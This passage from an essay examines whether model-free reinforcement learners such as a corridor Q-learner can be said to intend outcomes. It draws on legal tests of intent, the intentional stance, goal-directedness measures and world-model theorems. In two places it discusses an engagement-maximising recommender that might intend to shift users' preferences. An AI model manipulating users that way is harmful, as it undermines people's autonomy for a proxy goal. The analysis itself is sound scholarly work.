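The part of the last condition that a model-free agent is most likely to meet is the part about alternatives, which requires the least of the agent's mind. Ashton defends it as a description of what courts do when they can't directly observe what a defendant was thinking. Someone who aims a loaded gun at another person's head and fires had other options that were less likely to harm anyone. In the corridor, however, this test gives the wrong answer because it doesn't distinguish the agent's goal from a side effect.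 From cell 3, A leads to the squeaky floor of cell 4 and B does not. By this test, anyone who knows this and presses A intends the squeak, even if she only wants to leave.

### Fast thinking and habits

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided thinking into System 1, which is fast, automatic and effortless, and System 2, which is slow and analytical. Ashton and Franklin place model-free agents entirely in System 1, because they react to a situation by looking up an action. They cite Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognising a familiar situation and repeating what one did before. Most human behaviour may work like this, and we still call much of it intentional, so a lack of planning can't by itself rule out intent.

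Criminal law offers some support for this view. Someone who kills after losing control under provocation acts largely on System 1 thinking, and the defence reduces the blame without removing it. But courts have cleared some people who acted while asleep, because they were not aware of what they were doing. Ashton and Franklin concede that if a model-free agent is more like a sleeper than a provoked killer, perhaps it can't act intentionally.

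Ashton and Franklin also warn against relying too much on the theory of System 1 and System 2. Even its supporters don't agree on what defines each system or how the two interact. If System 2 starts only when it detects a problem, some analytical process must already have been running to detect it. If both systems always run, the mind wastes effort whenever they would give the same answer. Critics add that a task may take longer because it needs more of the same kind of thinking. Ashton and Franklin say that an algorithm gains no scientific validity from resembling either system.

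Schlosser, in *Dual-system theory and the role of consciousness in intentional action* (2019), rejects the idea that only System 2, the system for conscious deliberation, produces intentional action. He cites an estimate that people consciously control only about 5% of their behaviour, so this idea would make nearly all behaviour, including habits, unintentional. In Donald Davidson's example, a cook adds spice to a stew to improve its taste. The cook may be thinking about something else, but he still adds the spice intentionally.

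Ashton and Franklin quote Davidson's remark that people don't deliberate every time they act intentionally. Schlosser quotes a further condition from the same page, that the person must have attitudes and beliefs from which he could have reasoned that the action was desirable, if he had been aware of them and had the time. The cook meets this condition because he knows what spice does to a stew, but the Q-learner doesn't, because it has no beliefs about where the buttons lead.

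Schlosser adds a condition about how the habit began. The cook's habit is intentional because he used to add spice with conscious intent, or at some point endorsed doing so, and could still say why he does it. Someone else may absorb an automatic link between a social stereotype and rude behaviour just by living in a certain culture. If she acts on that link without realising it, Schlosser is inclined to say that she does not act intentionally. The Q-learner's habits grew out of random button presses that it never made on purpose or endorsed, so they look more like the absorbed link than the cook's habit. A planner that worked out a route, stored the button presses and stopped searching would be closer to the cook, but only if it could still retrieve its reasons.

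The habits Schlosser defends are also more flexible than the Q-learner's table. In some experiments, people who had seen words related to helping were more likely to help in a later task. Helping usually has to suit the situation, so most researchers in the field explain the effect by a goal that guides behaviour outside awareness, together with beliefs about how to achieve it. They don't think a fixed link between stimulus and response could produce the effect. Schlosser acknowledges that several attempts to repeat some of the best-known experiments failed or found much smaller effects. Even if the effects are real, they support intent only in automatic processes that represent a goal, whereas the Q-learner's table contains just fixed links.

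Ashton and Franklin find a closer parallel in robotics. In 1991 Rodney Brooks proposed "intelligence without representation", a design in which a machine's behaviour is a direct function of its environment. Ashton and Franklin report that Wallis showed in 2004 how to build a system with beliefs, desires and intentions on this design without symbols. In Wallis's view, the intelligence of such a system depends on the agent and its environment together. This fits the Q-learner, because pressing A achieves something only in a corridor with the right wiring. But it also suggests that the intention belongs to the agent and the corridor jointly, rather than to the model-free agent alone.

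### The disappointment test

Ashton and Franklin admit that it seems contradictory to say that an agent intends outcomes but has no idea what its actions lead to. They suggest, without working out the details, that one could take agents with value functions and test what they aim at by what disappoints them. The obvious candidate for disappointment is the term in brackets in the Q-learning update, known as the prediction error:

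error = r + 0.9 × V(next) − Q(s, a)

V(next) is the best score in the cell where the agent lands, or zero if the episode has ended. A negative error means that things went worse than the stored score. The trained Q-learner would produce these errors in the corridor:

| Cell and button | What happens | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, A | It reaches the exit and gets the usual reward | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
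| 4, A | It reaches cell 5, but someone has removed the reward | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |
| 4, A | The wind blows it back to cell 2 | 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 1 | −0.271 |
| 4, A | It reaches the exit, but the reward is only 0.729 | 0.729 + 0 − 1 | −0.271 |
| 3, A | It reaches cell 4, but the floor doesn't squeak | 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 | 0 |
| 3, A | The wind carries it straight to the exit | 1 + 0 − 0.9 | +0.1 |

The test handles the squeak correctly. A silent floor makes no difference to the error, so the squeak is a side effect.

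The negative errors are harder to interpret. The largest loss occurs when the agent reaches cell 5, the outcome it supposedly intends, and gets no reward. When it fails to reach cell 5, the loss is much smaller because it can walk back. An error of −0.271 could mean that the wind blew the agent away from the exit or that it reached the exit and found a smaller reward. The error measures how much value the agent lost but does not show which outcome it missed. Yau and co-authors had already proved a more general limit of this kind for value functions.

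In the last row, the agent skips cell 4, which the planner would have intended to enter as a means to the exit. The prediction error is positive, so no disappointment reveals the means. The begging letter raised the same problem, because the writer wasn't disappointed when Pat sent money without believing her. Duff could solve it by asking what the writer believed when she sent the letter. The prediction error can't be used this way because the agent computes it only after acting and seeing where it has landed.

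An observer could avoid the delay by working out in advance the error for each place A might lead. The scores would come from the agent, but the observer would have to supply the list of places and their rewards, which amounts to a model. The test also doesn't apply to every model-free agent. A Q-learner no longer needs to compute errors once it stops learning, and a policy that contains only "press A" has no scores to compute them from.

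### Explaining the policy

Ashton and Franklin use an example from Simon to show why explanation needs a model. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A woman who has solved it can't explain how she did it without either the puzzle in front of her or a model of it in her head, and her friends need one or the other to understand what she did. Ashton and Franklin argue that a policy is likewise extremely difficult for anyone to explain once it is separated from the environment in which the agent learned it.

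The claim that a model-free agent can't explain its own intent depends on what the agent contains. A Q-learner's table contains too little for the agent to do so, but a large network might contain more. In practice, it is also hard to instruct an agent not to lie if it can't predict the effects of its actions.

The claim that nobody can explain the agent without a model rests on what an explanation is. Explaining a press of A requires saying which outcome it was meant to produce and how, and nobody can say how without knowing what A does. The same applies to explaining a planner or a person. An outsider who knows what A does, such as the engineer with the floor plan, can still explain the Q-learner.

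Ashton and Franklin conclude that a model is vital for explaining behaviour and "therefore" for identifying intent. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because one can sometimes identify an agent's likely goal without being able to explain its actions. A programmer who knows that she gave a reward only for reaching cell 5 can guess that the agent is trying to get there, even if she has forgotten which button does what. She still needs a model to check whether it has learned how to get there and to distinguish means from side effects. In one of their examples, a recommender system built to maximise engagement might intend to change its users' preferences if that is necessary for the engagement it achieves. Finding out whether it is necessary requires a causal analysis that the recommender can't do. Ashton and Franklin reasonably reply that this inability doesn't show that the recommender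 lacks intent.

### Why the training environment

Simon's illustration doesn't show that the model must come from the training environment. The woman's friends could follow her explanation using a different Tower of Hanoi set with the same rules. Ashton and Franklin need a further argument, which they take from the law. Intent is a mental state of the actor, so a court should judge it using the model or other means the actor used to form its strategy. A model-free agent formed its strategy from its training data, so the court should use that data or whatever generated it.

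This difficulty doesn't usually arise with human defendants, because jurors share a common understanding of the world with them. Ashton explains that courts often treat what an ordinary person would have known as evidence of what the defendant knew. Algorithms come in many designs, and none is guaranteed to know a particular thing. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has suggested asking what an algorithm could reasonably be capable of, given the current state of the technology, but a court would then depend on AI experts for the answer.

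A juror's first impression of a Q-learner's intent can be wrong. If she sees it heading for a door, she will assume that it wants to leave, even if it learned to press A in a corridor where doing so rang a bell. She could correct this mistake from the training record, but the record would not show what the Q-learner believed, and such records sometimes fit more than one goal.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), which Ashton discusses, the Singapore Court of Appeal judged an algorithm's trades by looking back to how the algorithm was created. A trading program had made deals at about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set an extreme price nine months earlier so that the program could operate safely if market data disappeared, and an error at the exchange then made the data disappear. The exchange cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because of a mistake. Because the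 program was deterministic, the court considered what the programmer had known and intended when creating it, and it rejected the exchange's argument. This approach is harder to apply to a Q-learner, because no programmer chose its individual moves and the nearest equivalent to those choices is its training.

Ashton and Franklin end with the "possible conclusion" that model-free agents can be called intentional only in conjunction with their training environment. They may mean that the environment is evidence of the agent's intent, in which case deleting the simulator and the logs would destroy the evidence but leave the intent unchanged. Or they may mean that the environment is part of what has the intent, as Wallis's view suggests. Only the first reading fits their legal argument, in which they treat intent as a mental state of the actor, because a corridor is not part of the Q-learner's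 mind. But on that reading, they still have to say which state of the Q-learner the training records are evidence of.

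## The view that an observer's model is enough

On this view, an agent has a goal if assuming that it has that goal is a good way to predict its behavior. The observer needs a model of the agent's surroundings to work out what something with that goal would do there, but the agent doesn't need one. Nobody has to find a state inside a Q-learner that counts as its intent, and a Q-learner and a planner that take the same actions have the same goals.

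The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. Someone taking the design stance considers how its maker designed it to work. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that chooses actions based on its beliefs and desires. Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing beliefs and desires to a thing when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

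*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of his examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it starts heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be warm" are about equally simple. The paper also considers the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose good moves just by reacting to the position, without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

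Several researchers have since expressed the stance as calculations. This partly answers Heyes and Dickinson's complaint about sunflowers, because by those calculations a goal should not be attributed if it predicts behavior no better than the alternatives.

### A goal against a mechanism

Orseau and colleagues compare two families of descriptions. A "device" description states how the system responds to each input. An "agent" description names a goal and states that the system takes the best action for that goal, apart from some share of mistakes. The observer works out how probable the actual behaviour is under each family, averaging over all the descriptions in it. If both families start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

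P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [ P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device) ]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The agents' goals were the balloons, and the devices responded only to the cell in front and their own last move. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the behaviour was roughly 900 times more probable under the agent family. The agent family also fit the behaviour better when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall, the device family fit much better. Shah's maze-solver would probably count as a device too, since "keep your right hand on the wall" predicts all its detours and "get to the exit" does not.

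In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. It counted as an agent only if the observer allowed for a change of goal. If the observer assumed a single fixed goal, the device family explained the path better.

The same calculation gives a tie in the corridor. Suppose the device has a fixed tendency p to press A in every cell, and the observer considers all values of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of four presses of A is the average of p⁴, which is 1/5. The agent family consists of tendencies to press the best button for reaching cell 5. That button is always A, so the probability is again 1/5, and further walks from cell 1 to the exit leave the two equal. If the observer instead describes the device as a table with a separate tendency for each cell, each press has a probability of 1/2 under this description. Four presses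 therefore have a probability of 1/16, and the probability that the system is an agent rises to about 76%. The walk is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mechanisms the observer considered.

The observer therefore needs a list of possible goals, a list of possible mechanisms, and a map of the environment to work out the best route to each goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the list of mechanisms could in principle include every computable one, with shorter programs given more weight. If the weighting penalises a device description for its computing time but not an agent description for its planning calculations, nearly everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues propose penalising goals more heavily.

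### How much a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the list of mechanisms and compare a goal with random guessing. Inverse reinforcement learning asks which goal a system is pursuing, whereas they ask how far the system can be seen as pursuing a goal at all. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is:

MEG(π) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( ln π′(a | s) − ln (1/n) ) ]

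The sum runs over the decisions the agent makes under its actual policy π, and n is the number of available actions. Each π′ is a prediction of how something with the supposed goal would act. There is one prediction for every level of success, and each is as random as that level allows, so the observer assumes nothing else about the agent. In a Markov decision process, these predictions give each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is a modified value function for the supposed goal. A β of zero means choosing actions at random, and a very large β means almost always taking the best action. The observer uses the β that best predicts the agent's actions.

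For example, a mouse that can go left or right goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 80%, and its average log-probability is −0.50. A 50/50 prediction would average −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score ln 2, or 0.69, the maximum for any goal in a choice between two actions.

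In the corridor, suppose the agent has four presses, starting from cell 1, and the discount makes earlier success better. With a large β, the goal "reach cell 5" gives A a probability of almost 1 in every cell. The gain is then ln 2 for each press and 2.77 nats for the whole walk. The Q-learner and the planner both get this score, because the formula depends on what they press and not on how they chose it. Other goals do well too:

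| Supposed goal | Presses it predicts | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Reach cell 5 | All four | 2.77 |
| Make the floor of cell 4 squeak once | The first three | 2.08 |
| Press A | All four | 2.77 |
| None, since all outcomes are equally good | None | 0 |

The squeak scores lower than the exit only because an agent that wanted the squeak would have no preference about the last press. If the exit door squeaked instead of the floor, the two would score the same. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's decisions affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the agent appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the final one. They point out that observers therefore needn't look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But the result also means that a high score doesn't show whether an outcome is an end or a means.

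As with "press A", any agent that acts without randomness gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring goals over states of the world and leaving out the agent's own actions. An agent that consistently avoids an outcome can also score as high as one that seeks it, but multiplying the score by −1 whenever the agent does worse than chance would fix that.

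They tested the measure on a small grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. With one goal square in the corner, an optimal agent scored 37.8 for the reward it was trained on. Widening the goal to three squares cut the score to 16.8, because more policies do well at a wider goal, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. With four squares, the score rose slightly to 18.9. The researchers also used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the agent's behaviour, and those scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal covering only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did. This suggests that an observer who infers an agent's goal from its reward function can miss a narrower goal that fits its behaviour more closely.

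MEG requires the observer to be able to run other policies in the environment and measure what happens, but it doesn't require a written-out model. A simulator would be enough, but a log of the agent's own behaviour would not, because the observer has to know what other actions would have led to.

### Close to the best way of causing a collision

Both methods start with an agent and look for its goal. After an accident, investigators start with the outcome and want to know whether the agent intended it. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose an "intention-quotient" for this:

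ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_agent is the probability that the outcome follows from the agent's policy. P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could have given it. The gap between them, which they call the scope of agency, is how much difference the agent could have made. They find evidence of intent only if both the quotient and the gap are large.

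In their example, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a crossing when the road was slippery and a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73, so the car acted almost as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, so no policy could have changed the outcome much. They therefore varied the road surface, the pedestrian's caution and the presence of the truck, and asked what the same policy would do. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope of agency reached their threshold of 0.5, which they took as evidence of intent. A second policy's quotient was still about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, which was inconclusive. A third policy's quotient was 0.14, which was evidence that it did not intend the collision.

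This method requires more information than the other two. It needs the agent's full policy and a correct model of everything relevant in its surroundings, which for one street crossing meant about 120,000 states. Whoever applies it must also decide which policies are reasonable. Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because otherwise the safest policy would be not to drive.

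In the corridor, the quotient for reaching cell 5 is 1 in every cell, since the agent is certain to get there and could have stayed away forever by pressing B. But in cells 1 to 3, the quotient for the squeak is also 1, for the same reason. Unlike MEG, this method can't use the last press to tell the two outcomes apart, because it examines one outcome at a time and only up to the moment when that outcome occurs. It would have the same problem with Bratman's two pilots. If every way of destroying the factory kills the children, the pilot who wants only the factory destroyed is as effective at killing them as the one who wants them dead. Cano Córdoba and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's policy doesn't reveal its beliefs, and partly for that reason they claim only "incomplete evidence" of intent.

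### Changing what the actions do

A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as a purpose-built plug. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to criticise methods that consider only what a system actually does. They also point out that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, describing it by a goal can't be much shorter than describing it directly, which is much the same problem as the tie in the corridor. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock isn't an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

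Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It goes the way it chooses with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9, so the mouse gets it with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will switch. It will also switch if they change the ice so that it usually slips. They can then find out what the mouse ultimately wants by making the cheese independent of where it ends up. If it stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. The same experiment in the corridor would distinguish wanting the exit from wanting the squeak, because a learner rewarded for reaching cell 5 would still go there after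 the squeak was disconnected from cell 4.

The drawback is that the observer must know how the system came to be, or at least be able to make it again under different conditions. A thermostat won't change its behaviour if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects.

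How a system was built can also affect what it seems to be trying to do. Some researchers had proposed a recommender that aims for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and argued that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the model came from. If engineers fitted it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. On their definition, the recommender would then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, though a diagram of the finished system wouldn't show this.

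Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents and goals, but only under strong assumptions, including that every agent responds optimally to every change. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, later criticised the procedure for depending on how the observer labels the variables. The observer must specify which variables stand for events, such as where the mouse goes, and which stand for the rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. Whether a diagram of a situation contains an agent can depend on whether the observer includes the second kind of variable.

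### A table that plays as well as a planner

Orseau and colleagues' method and MEG each give the same score to the two tic-tac-toe programs in Shah's example, one of which searches for its moves while the other looks them up in a table. Many people find this absurd because the lookup table doesn't seem to have any goals.

A defender of the intentional stance can accept the result. Someone who has watched the table play a few games and supposes that it wants to win can predict its moves in positions she has never seen, which she couldn't do from the moves she watched alone. A system as large as AlphaGo's network also has a mechanical description, but no person could use it to predict a move. In a case as small as the corridor, "it presses A" predicts the agent's behavior just as well as a goal does, and a defender can admit that talk of goals is optional there.

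The two programs also differ by the standard of prediction once the rules change. Suppose three corners now win the game. The program that searches will play for corners as soon as someone updates its rules, while the table will keep playing for lines. An observer who had said that both wanted to win would now be wrong about the table. MacDermott and colleagues concede that MEG covers only the conditions in which the observer measures it, and suggest that testing under changed conditions might separate an agent's true goals from ones that merely happen to fit. A careful observer would therefore attribute a narrower goal to the table, or the same goal with a warning about where it applies. This is a good reply, but it concedes that model-free and model-based agents are judged alike only while their surroundings stay the same. A frozen Q-learner also fails Kenton and colleagues' test outright.

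The Q-learner that trained with a bell instead of an exit is a harder case. In the ordinary corridor, it scores 2.77 nats for "reach cell 5". That goal predicts its behaviour perfectly, yet reaching an exit plays no part in why it behaves that way. Someone who thinks that having a goal is just being predictable in this way can say that the agent now has that goal. But if a court identifies intent to learn why the agent acted, the score gives the wrong answer.

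### Who chooses the variables

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure agency except relative to choices that the observer has made, which they call a reference frame. They consider four conditions that a system must meet to be an agent, and find such a choice in each:

- It must have a boundary. A person holding a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick, and a neural network could count as an agent with or without its first few layers.
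- It must be the source of its own actions. Whether it is depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues say of their own method.
- It must have a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
- It must adapt to what it encounters. A fixed policy adapts if any change of action counts, since it acts differently in different states, but not if adapting means changing the policy.

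Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition and proof to later work, but the corridor example supports it. An observer who records cells will report that the agent seeks cell 5, one who records sounds will report that it seeks the squeak, and one who records buttons will report that it seeks to press A.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MEG on conceptual and technical grounds and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats goals and beliefs as a perspective that an observer may adopt rather than as properties of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent, and questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle.

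One reply is that a measurement can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but the police can measure it because everyone agrees to measure it relative to the road. Once an observer has fixed the variables, anyone can check the 2.77 nats. Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, in the spirit of Dennett. That would rule out the rock's wish to convince people, which predicts nothing that physics doesn't. It would not choose between "reach cell 5" and "press A", since both predict every press. Swapping the buttons would distinguish them, but the observer would then be using Kenton and colleagues' method and would again have to decide whether training is part of the agent.

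Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's trolley case also raised the problem of variables, but there the agent's own model determines which variables to use, because the question is how the agent divides up the world. The planner's map has cells in it, so an observer has a reason to describe its goal in terms of cells. The Q-learner's table also has a row for each cell, but nothing in it represents a cell as the result of pressing a button. An observer who describes the Q-learner's goal as reaching cell 5, and not as making a noise, has to justify that choice in some other way, perhaps by which outcomes matter legally.

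## The view that capable agents contain a model in any case

The first three views assume that some agents have no model of their world. On the fourth view, only agents with limited abilities lack one, because an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its environment works, however it was trained. If so, the most capable agents would all have a model, and nobody would need to ask whether they could have intentions without one.

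*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical version of this view. The paper contrasts this view with Brooks's "intelligence without representation" and his claim that the world is its own best model. The proof relies only on what the agent does, so it applies equally to a table, a neural network and a planner.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

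The Q-learner in the corridor learned from a single reward and cannot be given a different goal. A goal-conditioned agent takes a goal and the history so far, and returns an action. It might press A when told to reach cell 5 and B when told to reach cell 1.

Richens and colleagues build goals from simple conditions that the agent must meet now, at the next step or later. A condition can specify a state, an action or both. A sequential goal is a list of conditions to meet in order, and its depth n is the length of the list. "Reach cell 4, then cell 1, then cell 4 again" has a depth of 3. A composite goal consists of several lists, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely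 the robot is to find an engineer.

The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must satisfy:

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) · max P(success)

An agent's failure rate is measured relative to the best possible policy. If that policy would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.04 must succeed at least 48% of the time. This condition concerns only competence, so the agent doesn't need to have consistent preferences or reason in any particular way.

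The environment must have a finite number of states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must see which state it is in and be able to get from any state to any other. The corridor meets that last condition only if cell 5 no longer ends the episode and B leads back to cell 4, so we assume both changes from here on.

### Reading a probability from a choice

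Suppose button A is faulty in cell 3. It moves the agent to cell 4 with a probability of 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is. An observer who doesn't know this probability can find it out from a competent agent. She puts the agent in cell 1 and gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. Both require it to press A in cell 3 ten times, returning there after each success. If its first press in cell 1 is A, it achieves the goal when the button works at most k times out of ten. If its first press is B, it achieves the goal when the button works more than k times.

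The agent can't influence how often the button works, so its only real decision is which count is more likely:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Best first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | B |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | B |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | A |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | A |

The observer raises k from zero until the agent switches from B to A. An optimal agent switches at 7, the median number of successes, so the observer estimates the probability as 7 out of 10, or 0.7. The estimate is rougher for a less reliable agent. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may take an option with only half the better option's chance of success, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. The observer recovers a complete world model by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state.

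Theorem 1 gives the accuracy. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then for any depth n above 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.10 at a depth of 51 and 0.05 at a depth of 201, so halving it takes roughly four times the depth. Longer goals can make up for a high failure rate, so an agent with δ = 0.9 would give the same bound of 0.05 at a depth of 1,921. Rare events are harder to recover. For P = 0.01 and δ = 0.04, the bound at a depth of 201 is about as large as P itself, so the agent might never have learned that the event can happen.

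Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained to handle a wide range of long tasks without learning a world model. Their proof requires competence at only a small set of either-or goals, and they expect that other sets of simple tasks would also work. But their goals are close to bets on how often a button works, and an agent that always bets well unsurprisingly has the odds somewhere in its policy. How much the theorem shows about capable agents in general therefore depends on how many ordinary tasks involve such bets, and the maintenance robot's choice suggests that many do.

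### Agents that look only one step ahead

Some agents have goals that concern only the immediate result of their next action. Theorem 2 shows that such an agent can be optimal even though its choices put no limits on the transition probabilities.

For example, an observer might tell an agent in cell 3 to be in cell 4 at the next step, and see it press A. A might always work and B never, or both might lead to cell 4 with the same probability, in which case pressing A is optimal whatever that probability is. The choice shows that A is at least as good as B for getting to cell 4, but not how good either is. With longer goals, the observer can make the agent compare the number of times the button works over many presses with a number she chooses, and that comparison reveals the probability.

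### Agents with a single goal

Theorem 1 doesn't cover the original Q-learner. That agent takes no goal as an input, so an observer can't offer it a choice of goals. Its four presses of A would also be right in many other corridors, such as one where pressing A in cell 1 moves the agent straight to cell 3.

A single-goal policy still contains some information about its environment. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy that maximises discounted reward contains N log M bits, where N is the number of states and M is the number of actions. This holds for any reward function that doesn't value all states equally. If the agent chooses between two buttons in each of four cells, the formula gives 4 bits, one per cell for which button is better. A transition probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so 4 bits are far too few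 to specify the corridor's probabilities. An observer gains these 4 bits only if she knows which reward the policy maximises.

This limits what "capable" can mean in the fourth view. The theorem requires an agent to be good at many goals. AlphaZero with its search switched off plays board games extremely well, but its only goal is to win, so it doesn't meet this requirement.

The good regulator theorem, an older result that seems to cover single-goal agents too, is much weaker than it sounds, according to Richens and colleagues. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. They then interpreted this assignment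 of actions to states as a model. But the policy could assign the same action to every state, so by that standard "always press A" would be a model of the corridor, even though nobody could use it to predict where A leads.

Leonard Savage's 1954 representation theorem shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had beliefs and were maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that someone might be able to fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, which may have learned nothing about its environment. Their own theorem concerns the environment's real transition probabilities, which a random agent cannot match.

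### Twenty states and five actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then gave each agent either-or goals and estimated the transition probabilities from its choices.

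The agents badly violated the theorem's assumptions. At every level of training and every depth, they failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked, with a mean error at depth 50 of 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. For the best-trained agents, raising the depth from 100 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.032 to 0.031, probably because the error was by then limited by what the agents had learned. Richens and colleagues also recorded the greatest depth at which each agent kept its *average* failure rate to 0.04. The error fell as that depth increased, at about the rate in the theorem.

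The probabilities for one state and action add up to 1 across 20 possible next states, so they average 0.05. If the mean error covers all of those states, guessing zero every time would have given a mean error of 0.05. On that basis, an error of 0.034 is a modest improvement over guessing zero, and an error of 0.157 is worse.

A bigger limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training and planned with them. The procedure had access only to the agents' choices, but the agents calculated those choices from the same probabilities the procedure was meant to recover. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can extract a model from an imperfect agent that has one, but it doesn't test whether model-free training produces a model.

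### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never acts randomly and always knows what state it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent that acts randomly may press A first on some occasions and B first on others, so the observer looks for the value of k at which A becomes the more frequent choice. This works only if the failure rate is below 1/2. An agent allowed a failure rate of 1/2 could toss a coin every time and reveal nothing, because a coin toss succeeds at least half as often as always taking the better option. The estimates are also less accurate. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.04, the error bound is about 0.18 at a depth of 51 and 0.08 at a depth of 201.

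Cifuentes also shows that an observer can use much simpler goals if the agent doesn't act randomly. She asks whether the agent would rather bet on the faulty button working some number of times in a row or failing some number of times in a row. Three successes in a row have a probability of 0.343, one failure has a probability of 0.3, and four successes in a row have a probability of 0.240. An optimal agent will therefore bet on three successes rather than one failure, but on one failure rather than four successes. The observer can work out from those two choices alone that the button works between 68% and 72% of the time.

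The theorem also holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the agent in the corridor is blindfolded. The either-or goals have no deadline, so it can press buttons at random and will eventually have pressed A in cell 3 ten times. Its only real decision is still its first press, which it can get right only if its policy reflects how often the button works.

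Cifuentes calls this counterintuitive and explains that it is possible because the goals refer to the actual cells, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the corridor. A penalty for taking too long might also make the finding false. With goals that refer to the actual cells, the blindfolded agent's policy would contain a model, but the agent would fail one of Ashton's conditions for intent because it could not observe or infer the outcome.

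### Models that are accurate only in places

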